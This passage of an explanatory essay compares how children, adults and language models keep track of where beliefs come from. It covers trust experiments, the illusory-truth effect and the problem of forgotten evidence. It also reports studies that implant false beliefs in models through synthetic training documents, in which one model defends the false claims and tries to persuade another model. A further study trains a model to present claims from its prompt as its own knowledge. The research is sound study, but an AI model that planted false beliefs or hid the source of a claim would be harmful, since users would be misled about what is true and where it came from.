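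A second study, of 62 children aged four to seven, varied the share of false statements from none to 80 percent. It presented each statement as a separate search result, read by a different voice. Children again checked more when they had heard more false statements, and older children adjusted their checking more than younger ones. Because each voice read only one statement, the children seem to have judged the results as a whole.

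The extra checking would help children detect a false claim. Suppose two of the 20 zorpies did not have three eyes. A child who checked two would have about a 20 percent chance of finding an exception, and a child who checked seven would have a 59 percent chance. In the researchers' own simulations, based on how many zorpies each child had checked, the children who had encountered false statements were also more likely to find an exception.

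But the errors were obvious, and checking took one tap. A falsehood can make children warier only if they notice it, and most real claims are harder to check. The study also leaves open whether the children distrusted the book, the computer or the experimenter. It still shows that a four-year-old can respond to doubt by looking for evidence instead of simply accepting or rejecting the claim.

### Remembering where a fact came from

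Children can remember for days which person is reliable. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that three- and four-year-olds still preferred a previously accurate informant up to a week later, even when nobody had asked them which informant was accurate.

Young children often have trouble remembering how they learned a fact. Gopnik and Graf (1988) let children aged three to five find out what was in a drawer by looking, being told or working it out from a clue, then asked them how they knew. Five-year-olds could usually say, but three-year-olds often could not, even though they knew what was in the drawer.

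Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught four- and five-year-olds new facts and then asked how long they had known them. Many children, especially the younger ones, said they had known the facts for a long time or always, though they had learned them minutes before. They remembered the facts but not being taught them, so their beliefs were unsourced.

A child may know that a woman gets names wrong and still hold beliefs that came from her, without being able to tell which ones. The child's distrust protects against what the woman says next but does little about what she said earlier.

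The following abilities, with the ages at which researchers have found them, offer a standard for comparing language models with children.

| Ability | Age |
|---|---|
| Noticing a wrong name for a familiar object | 16 months |
| Preferring a speaker who knows to one who admits ignorance | 3 years |
| Avoiding a speaker who has made errors, when another is available | 3 years, if the speakers are easy to tell apart |
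| Considering whether a speaker could see or feel the relevant thing | 3 to 4 years, in some tasks |
| Comparing how often two speakers have been wrong | 4 years |
| Trusting one's own eyes over a reliable speaker | 4 years |
| Checking new claims more after meeting false ones | 4 to 7 years |
| Saying how one learned a fact | Improves between 3 and 5 years |
| Trusting a speaker less for being wrong while sure than for a wrong guess | Adults; mixed evidence at 4 years |

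## How do adults keep or lose track of where a belief came from?

Most adults know that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, but few could say who told them. In this they resemble the children who learned a fact and minutes later believed they had always known it. With recent beliefs, adults can usually say whether they read something, heard it from a friend or worked it out for themselves. Psychologists have studied how they do this and when they fail.

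### Memories carry no labels

In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed that people infer where a memory came from by examining what the memory is like, rather than by retrieving a stored note of its origin. This kind of judgement is called source monitoring.

Suppose a woman remembers that her neighbour is moving to Spain. If the memory includes his voice and the stairwell where they talked, she will conclude that he told her. If it includes the effort of connecting a "for sale" sign with a Spanish phrasebook, she will conclude that she worked it out. She can also ask whether a source is plausible. If she seems to remember hearing the news from him at a party he couldn't have attended, she may decide that she dreamed it.

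People make most judgements about where a memory came from quickly and hardly notice doing so. They can also check more slowly, by searching for related memories and reasoning about them, but they often skip this. In a 1989 experiment by Lindsay and Johnson, people looked at a picture of an office and then read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. When asked only whether they had seen each object, many said yes to ones they had only read about. Those who had to say where they had come across each object largely avoided this mistake, so they must have had the information needed to tell the two sources apart.

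The framework grew out of earlier work by Johnson and Raye (1981) on reality monitoring, which means distinguishing what one perceived from what one thought or imagined. They argued that memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. These are only average differences, so a vivid daydream can be mistaken for a real event. In one of their group's experiments, people saw some pictures and imagined them a varying number of times. The more often they had imagined a picture, the more times they thought they had seen it.

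People can tell that something is familiar before they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it, which fits the idea that they have to work out its origin. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* mentions everyday mistakes that range from trivial, such as telling a joke to the person one heard it from, to grave, such as mistaking a dream of childhood abuse for a memory of a real event.

In 1984 Daniel Schacter and two colleagues told patients with memory disorders invented facts about famous people, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. The patients could sometimes repeat a fact soon afterwards without remembering that anyone had just told them, a failure called source amnesia. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) discuss evidence that older adults also have trouble remembering sources, and the possibility that ageing harms memory for sources more than memory for facts.

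### The sleeper effect

People may at first discount a claim from a speaker they distrust, then come to accept it later. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this by having Yale University students read four articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some booklets credited the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others credited it to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94 percent of the students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, while about 1 percent rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

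The main analysis covers 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The table gives the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the share in which it moved away.

| Named source | Immediately after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Distrusted | 6.6% | 14.0% |

The students had learned the facts in the articles equally well from trusted and distrusted sources. At first they were reluctant to believe the distrusted sources, but a month later they no longer were.

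Most of the students remembered who wrote what. Even among those who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, 55 percent could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that a source can lose its influence without being forgotten, if it stops coming to mind when the person thinks about the topic. Kelman and Hovland supported this in 1953 with a recorded talk. After three weeks, listeners' trust in the speaker had little effect on their opinions unless the researchers reminded them who he was.

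The 1951 result is weaker than its fame suggests. Over the four weeks, trusted sources lost influence and distrusted sources gained it. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but more than half of it came from the trusted sources' loss. The rise for distrusted sources was not significant by itself, and later researchers had trouble producing one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that the effect occurs reliably under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it.

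### Repetition feels like knowledge

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. Repetition raised ratings of false statements about as much as those of true ones.

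What people did at the first reading mattered more than what they did later. The effect of repetition was 0.42 when they had first done an unrelated task and only 0.10 when they had first judged whether each statement was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but specific signs of falsehood did. Some of these signs were about the source, such as a rule that everything said in a woman's voice was false. With these source cues, people rated repeated statements as much less true than new ones (−0.73), though this figure rests on only 16 estimates.

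Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who already know the answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised the truth ratings of false statements that contradicted things their participants knew. Claims such as "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" seemed somewhat truer the second time, but this doesn't mean that people came to believe them.

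Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations. In both, K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that the ease of reading a statement (its fluency) leads her to call it true, and G is the chance that she guesses "true" if neither settles the matter. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they call a false statement true is:

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

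If fluency comes first, it is:

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose the chance that people know the answer (K) is 0.9, the chance that they guess "true" (G) is 0.5, and repetition raises the chance that they rely on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of people who accept the falsehood would rise from 5.5 to 6 percent if people check their knowledge first, but from 14.5 to 24 percent if they rely on fluency first. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the fluency-first explanation better.

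*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reopened the question. It reports that, after some changes to the models, seven existing data sets did not clearly favour either one. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition had about half as much effect on absurd falsehoods (0.17) as on true statements (0.37), and only the knowledge-first model fitted the results. But in a second experiment, hints that brought the relevant knowledge to mind made people more accurate without shrinking the effect of repetition. Knowledge seems to give only partial protection, particularly against absurd claims. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes the effect on a topic many people have firm views about.

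Repetition can even change what people think they already knew. In four experiments with 773 people in total, Speckmann and Unkelbach asked participants whether they had known each trivia statement before the experiment (*Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, 2024). Participants said yes more often for statements they had read earlier in the session, and they named sources for this supposed knowledge. This was a failure of source monitoring, in which they mistook what they had just read for something they had long known.

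Relying on familiarity can be reasonable. People who choose reliable newspapers and truthful friends will hear more truths than falsehoods, so a familiar statement may well be more likely to be true than a new one, as *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out. But three friends who each saw an event provide better evidence than one friend who mentions it three times, and people can't tell these cases apart by familiarity alone. They need to remember who told them.

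### How carefully do adults check?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that adults are selective about what they believe, despite these failures. They define epistemic vigilance as a set of mental abilities that guard against being misinformed. It is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust others not to bump into them but still keep an eye out.

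Listeners can be vigilant about both the speaker and the content of a statement. A trustworthy speaker must be both competent and honest. A dealer may know a lot about Japanese prints but not be honest about the one she is selling. Listeners can also check content with little extra effort, because understanding a statement already requires them to recall related beliefs, which may conflict with it. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice that few people qualify so young. She must then either doubt the speaker or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.

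The psychologist Daniel Gilbert held that people first believe whatever they understand and reject it only afterwards, if at all. In his experiments, participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". When he distracted them as they processed that word, they later tended to remember false statements as true.

Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna isn't. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in which the automatic belief disappeared when a statement's falsity would matter, as with "Patrick is a good father". The same objection applies to most of the illusory truth experiments, which use trivia. But judging a statement's truth early makes a large difference, which suggests that people often don't evaluate such statements unless asked to.

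Vigilance towards speakers is limited because people are poor at spotting lies. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review, their average accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sperber and colleagues accept that behaviour gives liars away only slightly, and put more weight on reputation and on what the speaker stands to gain. Someone who lies to people they expect to meet again risks losing their trust. But listeners need to remember who lied to them to know whom to distrust, so this defence weakens as they forget their sources.

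### Is a lost source really a defect?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that forgetting the source of a belief isn't always a fault. If it were, nearly everything an educated person knows would be suspect. Memory and attention are limited, so he thought people shouldn't clutter their minds with things they don't need. They seldom need their original reasons once they have accepted a conclusion, and a full record would have to include the reasons for those reasons too.

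Harman then compared two rules for giving up beliefs. Under the stricter rule, a person should drop any belief that she cannot now connect with an adequate justification. Since people don't keep records of their justifications, they would have to give up most of what they believe, including the names of capital cities. Harman preferred a milder rule, under which a person should drop a belief only when she has positive reason to think her grounds for it were bad.

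Harman discussed experiments that show a drawback of not keeping track of where beliefs came from. Researchers asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were invented, students who had received high scores still thought they were better than average at the task. Harman attributed this to people no longer tracking which of their beliefs rest on the discredited evidence. His milder rule allows them to keep those beliefs, since they see no reason to doubt them. A reader who learns that a magazine made up its stories has the same problem. She has what philosophers call a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, but she can apply it only to the stories she remembers reading there.

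Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of forgotten evidence. In an example from Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Sally reads in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten the article and any other evidence for it. Most people would say her belief is still justified, but it is hard to say what justifies it.

On one view, memory preserves whatever justification a belief had when the person acquired it. Tyler Burge defended a version of this view, and treated testimony as passing content between people much as memory passes it from one time to another. The view implies that if Sally read a claim in an unreliable tabloid and has since forgotten where, her belief is unjustified. But she would feel just as sure, and could say just as much in her own defence, as if she had read it in a reliable newspaper, so it may seem unfair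 to judge her differently.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman replied to Goldman that Sally has evidence now, because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy and has reason to think her memory for such things is usually right. This treats the two Sallys alike, so the tabloid reader seems justified too. Similarly, if a belief is acceptable until one has a reason to doubt it, as Harman's rule holds, someone who knew her source was bad could improve her position by forgetting the source.

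Conee and Feldman give the clearest explanation of why losing a source is often harmless. Sally can reasonably trust her memory if she was reasonably careful about what entered it, for example by choosing a good newspaper and dismissing tabloid stories. She did that checking when she read the article, so she doesn't have to remember where she read it. Most human knowledge lacks a remembered source too, so a missing source cannot by itself be what is wrong with a language model's beliefs. It would be better to compare how carefully the information that people and models take in is selected, and what remains afterwards to support their beliefs.

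### What remains when the source is gone

People seldom forget a source completely. They may remember that a man told them something but not which man, or that they read it but not where. This partial memory is often enough to distinguish what they heard or read from what they guessed.

People also keep some sense of how much they know. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, had them say whether they would recognise it. They chose the right answer from a list more often when they had felt that they knew it. This sense is useful but easy to mislead. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voß and Rummel, 2024) reports that repetition makes people more confident in their judgements of both true and false statements. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, 2024) found that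 people are poor at allowing for this, particularly when they judge themselves.

Many people also know where they could look something up. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had participants type trivia statements into a computer, which named the folder where it had saved each one. Participants later recalled about half of the folders but only about a quarter of the statements. Sally may not know where she read about broccoli, but she can tell that she is fairly sure rather than certain, and she knows a dietitian could settle the question.

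## What does a language model keep of its sources during training?

Sally forgot where she read that broccoli is healthy, but she had chosen a good newspaper and could ignore the tabloids. Developers, not the model, select and filter a language model's training text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to predict everything that is left, including any falsehoods the filters missed. A model could still favor good sources somewhat as Sally did, by learning more from reliable documents than from unreliable ones. Researchers have found that this can happen in artificial conditions, but the apparent source seems to matter little when thousands of documents repeat the same claim.

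### What predicting the next word rewards

Training rewards a language model for recognising kinds of source and learning what each kind tends to say, because this helps it predict what comes next. Suppose half the documents answering a question are encyclopedia articles that say A, and the other half are joke posts that say B. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving each answer a probability of one half, for an average penalty (−log p) of about 0.69. If it can recognise an encyclopedia by its style, it can put nearly all its probability on A in the articles and on B in the joke posts, and the penalty falls almost to zero.

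Training does not reward a model for remembering which document supplied a fact. A model that has learned the date of a battle predicts it equally well whether the date came from a history book or an advertisement. The training procedure changes the weights slightly after each batch of documents, and the penalty does not require the weights to record which batch caused which change.

Models learn many attributions because writers include them. A model can learn that Darwin wrote a certain sentence just as it learns that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. But the attribution doesn't record where the model learned it, which may have been a book that misquoted Darwin.

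The children in the naming experiments heard two women give different names for the same brush. Language models seldom get such a direct comparison. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that they often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject. Researchers have trained models on text labelled with its web address or a document identifier, but *The SMeL Test* describes the results as small proofs of concept.

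### An experiment with two tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn which of two sources to believe. The researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and facts about 4,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so Cleopatra might become "xyz".

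The model trained on questions and answers that used only the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". It also trained on short definitions that stated who an alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

In the first stage of training, one tag always introduced true definitions and the other always introduced false ones. A definition with the unreliable tag might state that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in Britain. The definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model could learn the difference between the tags only by connecting information across documents.

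In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases for other people, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This time all the definitions were true, and there were no questions or answers to check them against. When the researchers then asked about these people, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag.

The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it. The model predicted the definitions themselves equally well with either tag. It had learned in the first stage to take more from one source than from the other, and it kept doing so with new material. The effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

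The effect also depended on how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag introduced true definitions half the time, it made no difference. When the tags predicted the truth 95 percent of the time, the model adopted the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones. The three-year-olds with the music machine, by contrast, followed the evidence but made little use of the speaker's record.

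The researchers also added definitions with a tag that the model had never encountered, and asked it directly whom the new aliases stood for. The model did better with the unknown tag than with the reliable one. This would make sense if it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, much as children may believe everyone until someone makes a mistake. But the researchers say they don't know the reason, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one.

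### Learning from a source without recording it

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also looked for a record of the tags in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to predict which tag had introduced an alias from the activations for a question about that alias. The probe failed when the definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

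The order matters because a model learns to predict what comes next. Training teaches it to produce the tag from the alias only if the tag comes after the alias. Other researchers have found the same weakness in models that learn "A is B" but fail to answer questions that require "B is A". If this also holds for ordinary prose, a newspaper's name at the top of a page may be hard to recover from a fact further down.

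A failed probe is only some evidence that a record is missing, because the record could be in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But if the record is missing, the tag affected how much the model learned from each definition and then left no trace that the model could use later. Sally is in a similar position, since she did her checking when she read the article. The model also has the same drawback as Sally, because it couldn't pick out the beliefs that came from the reliable tag if that tag turned out to be fraudulent.

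Training leaves some traces of a fact's history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model from Meta on six sets of facts about people with aliases, one set after another. A probe distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90 percent accuracy. After some extra training, the model itself could identify the stage at which it had learned an alias, with about 80 percent accuracy on aliases not used in the extra training.

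The researchers then trained the model for 30 more rounds on all six sets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, still above the 50 percent that guessing would give.

This trace shows when the model learned something, not from whom. It may not be a reliable record of time either, because extra training on one set made that set look more recent. When the researchers mixed the six sets from the beginning, the probe found no difference between them. Developers usually mix pretraining documents too, so timing would seldom identify a source.

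### Does it matter who the documents quote?

A random tag is a very artificial kind of source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more realistic ones. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers, for each of 24 false claims. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large model from Meta, on the documents for one claim at a time, along with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

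To test whether credibility mattered, they rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented but believable ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to how far the model's answers agreed with the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

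Other changes to the documents had much larger effects. The model adopted a claim more fully when the documents stated it directly and agreed on the details. Using many different kinds of document helped the model apply the claim to related subjects. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened the models' belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. A longer notice that identified the false parts did no better.

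When the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it wasn't. So a model can judge a source in its prompt and still fail to discount the same source in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests how models judge sources in the prompt, using newspapers, governments and social media. The Yale students who read *Pravda* on atomic submarines did discount the article, though only for a few weeks.

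One kind of instruction did keep a model from believing false claims in its training data. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which it had been told that the claims were false and that it had to pretend otherwise. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

### Why a tag worked and a famous name did not

The findings about tags and famous institutions come from very different conditions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the tag perfectly predicted, over thousands of definitions, whether a statement would agree with the rest of the training text. The people and institutions in the documents by Slocum and colleagues had no such track record within the experiment, so any effect of a famous name would have had to come from what the model learned about that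 name in pretraining.

The amount of repetition also differed. Each alias in the tag experiment had a single definition, which the model went through several times, so a small difference in how much it learned could show. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, although 10,000 were enough to produce strong belief in the more plausible claims on the simpler tests. If the model had learned only a quarter as much from each document with a weak source, 40,000 documents would still have had the same effect as 10,000, and the difference would barely have shown on those tests.

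Finally, the documents all agreed. Like a child who hears only one speaker, the model was given no better source that contradicted the false claim during that training.

So models can learn to take more from some sources than from others, but a large number of documents that agree can override this. It is not yet known which effect dominates in pretraining. The tag experiment used toy data, and the other experiment trained a model on false documents after its main training had finished. There is some evidence that style also matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites work showing that models trained on conflicting facts favour formal, well-written text. Formality is a clue to reliability, but false text can also be formal.

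### When does a claim become a belief?

A model can repeat a sentence from its training without believing it. Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth by testing whether a model also used a claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, and by examining the model's internals.

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the false claim but didn't mention it. After training it on the cake documents, for example, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The false claims often affected the answers, even when connecting the claim to the task took several steps of reasoning.

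To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four rounds of conversation. The model usually kept the more plausible false claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

A probe was trained on the model's internal representations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, it mostly classified the false claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false.

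These tests can separate belief from compliance. A model given a false claim in its prompt used it in many tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Editing the weights directly to replace one fact with another did poorly on all three kinds of test. Only training on documents produced claims that often passed all three.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and probed its activations for any simple pattern that separated true from false. They found one that exposed most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims that were exposed, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe may have detected that instead.

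Thinking for longer didn't help much either. The researchers let a model that writes out its reasoning think for longer and longer, but it changed its answer in at most about 10 percent of cases. In one case, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

Sometimes the tests gave conflicting results. The model trained on documents about gravity used the false inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no single answer to whether this model believes the law. For the more plausible claims, "belief" is a reasonable word, because the model asserts them, reasons from them and defends them.

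A model can learn a false source along with a false claim. One of the implanted claims was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and the background story for the documents credited this to a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi. When asked to improve a trading program, the trained model cited Marconi's 2018 research as its foundation. It had learned the citation as part of the story, but it could not point to the actual source, a set of documents that another model had written for an experiment.

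### When do correct answers win?

If sources matter so little, why doesn't training text full of contradictions leave models equally full of errors? One explanation is that truth is more common than any particular mistake. Another is that truth is easier to predict. In arithmetic, a single rule gives all the right answers, while careless errors follow no rule, so a model has to memorise them one by one. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, so a model under pressure to compress might favour the truth even when it is no more common than error.

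Krestnikov tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule. The models ranged from 3.5 million to about 3 billion parameters, which is very small compared with commercial systems.

Measuring the preference is harder than it looks. Suppose an error could take 12 forms, and a model with no preference puts half its probability on the correct answer and divides the other half equally among the errors. Each error gets about 4 percent, so the correct answer beats any one of them easily. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every possible error:

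share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50 percent on this measure. With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent. When the correct answer was compared with one error at a time, it won 87 percent of the comparisons, which would have made the model look far better. Smaller models did not favor the correct answer in the main experiment.

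When the errors followed one consistent rule, the preference disappeared. Scores were between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, slightly below 50 mainly because the wrong solutions were shorter. Models with 418 million parameters or more also stayed within about one point of 50. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct answer kept a small advantage there, which Krestnikov can't explain.

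When errors were consistent, the model preferred the more frequent answer to the correct one. If 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, it preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent.

The evidence for the compression idea is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Krestnikov claimed in an earlier version that models filter out complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones, but withdrew the claim because making a false rule store more numbers did not increase the correct answer's share. That share depended instead on whether the model could predict the error. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct answer's share fell to about 43 percent, although it was still more probable than that particular wrong answer.

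These results concern arithmetic and may not carry over to history or medicine, but they fit what Slocum and colleagues found about consistent documents. If a hundred people independently misremember a date, their errors will probably differ, and the right date can stand out. If they all copied one mistaken website, they will all give the same wrong date. A person who knows where the reports came from can count the copies as one report, but a model that keeps no record of this can judge only by their agreement.

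### Leaving out a source that is still in the prompt

A fact in the prompt has a visible source, unlike a fact in the weights. Models often mention that source, with phrases such as "according to the information provided". In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to stop doing this. They wanted a single model for use in research that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge.

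In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about as many as 10,000 false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated the claim, and treated that claim as established fact. The researchers then tested the model on claims it hadn't trained on, and counted how often it acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt as its source.

On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a false claim, it almost always said where the claim came from. After training, some answers also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true fact as outdated.

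The belief was shallower than one learned from documents about a single specific claim. The model abandoned its answer more often when a user pushed back. It was also more likely to mention the prompt when the claim was about an event after its original training.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. This reduced the mentions further, but it also made the main measure hard to trust, because a model might learn to leave out the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. They therefore also searched the model's activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". After the training on documents, these words were about as rare for false claims in the marked part of the prompt as for true ones.

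The source remained in the prompt throughout this experiment, but the model had learned to answer as if no source were needed. A user who saw only the answer could not tell that the claim came from a line of text someone had just typed.

### Passing on what people say, and finding out what is true

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the developmental psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models and children learn fundamentally differently. They compare models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already worked out. Children also learn from others, but they form their own ideas about how the world works, test them and revise them when the results are unexpected.

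In one of their tests, the task was to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a teapot with a round base would work. Children and adults usually chose the useful object, while the models of the time did so less often. Those models are now old, and their scores are little guide to how current ones would do. The argument about the evidence a learner gets is more lasting. A child who hears that a block starts the music machine can test this by putting the block on the machine, while a model in pretraining gets only another document.

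The training experiments mostly support this account of pretraining. In most of Krestnikov's tests, models absorbed consistent falsehoods about as readily as truths, and Slocum and colleagues could implant a false belief by adding documents. But training isn't completely neutral between truth and falsehood. A model that assigns 59 percent of the probability to the correct answer, after training on text that is right half the time, is slightly more accurate than that text.

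Post-training has also changed since the argument first appeared. Developers now train models extensively on math and programming problems, where a computer can check the result. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A program that crashes gets no reward, even if many people have written that it should work. Models can also use tools while answering, such as by running a program and reading the output. The model therefore now gets some evidence that isn't testimony, such as the result of a calculation or a failed test.

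This evidence covers only part of what models say. A search engine is also a tool, but it mostly returns more testimony. Rewards also train a model only in what they measure, and Sutradhar and Roger could use them to make a model leave out its source. A computer needs an answer key to check an answer about somebody's birthday, and somebody compiled that key from what other people had said or written.

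## Why does a model answer when it has nothing to go on?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, although the question asked it to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two ways. First, they prove mathematically that a model will make some errors of this kind after pretraining, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Second, they point out that most of the tests developers use to compare finished models give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know."

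### Writing valid statements and recognising them

A language model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to every question or by reciting documents from an error-free training set. But either kind of model is bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining is meant to teach. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that a model that predicts text well will make errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares the task of writing a statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid statements must in some sense be able to tell them from errors, so a model that can't tell them apart should write some errors. Computer scientists call this kind of argument, which ties the difficulty of one task to the difficulty of another, a reduction.

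To make the argument exact, let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Half the statements in the judging task are valid ones, as common there as in the training text, and half are random picks from E. The model needs no extra training for this. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

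error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong. The misjudgement rate is the share of statements in the judging task that the model gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in the kind of text it trained on.

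The proof considers the two ways a model can misjudge a statement: accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes that error at least as often as a random pick from E would produce it. If it rejects many valid statements, rejected statements make up a large share of the training text, and a calibrated model must write rejected statements equally often. At most |V| of these are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes, and the other rejected statements it writes must be errors.

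Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has never encountered the birthdays of 1,000 people. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements pairing one of these people with a birth date, and 364,000 false ones. With no information, the model gives each statement a probability of 1 in 365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so it rejects them all. It therefore judges every false statement correctly and every true one incorrectly, for a misjudgement rate of one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73 percent.

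The model in this example is perfectly calibrated, and it errs only because the software has to pick a date.

### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how often people a model has never read about will come up, even though nobody can list them. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of something new from the share of past observations that were of things seen only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and five of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5 percent.

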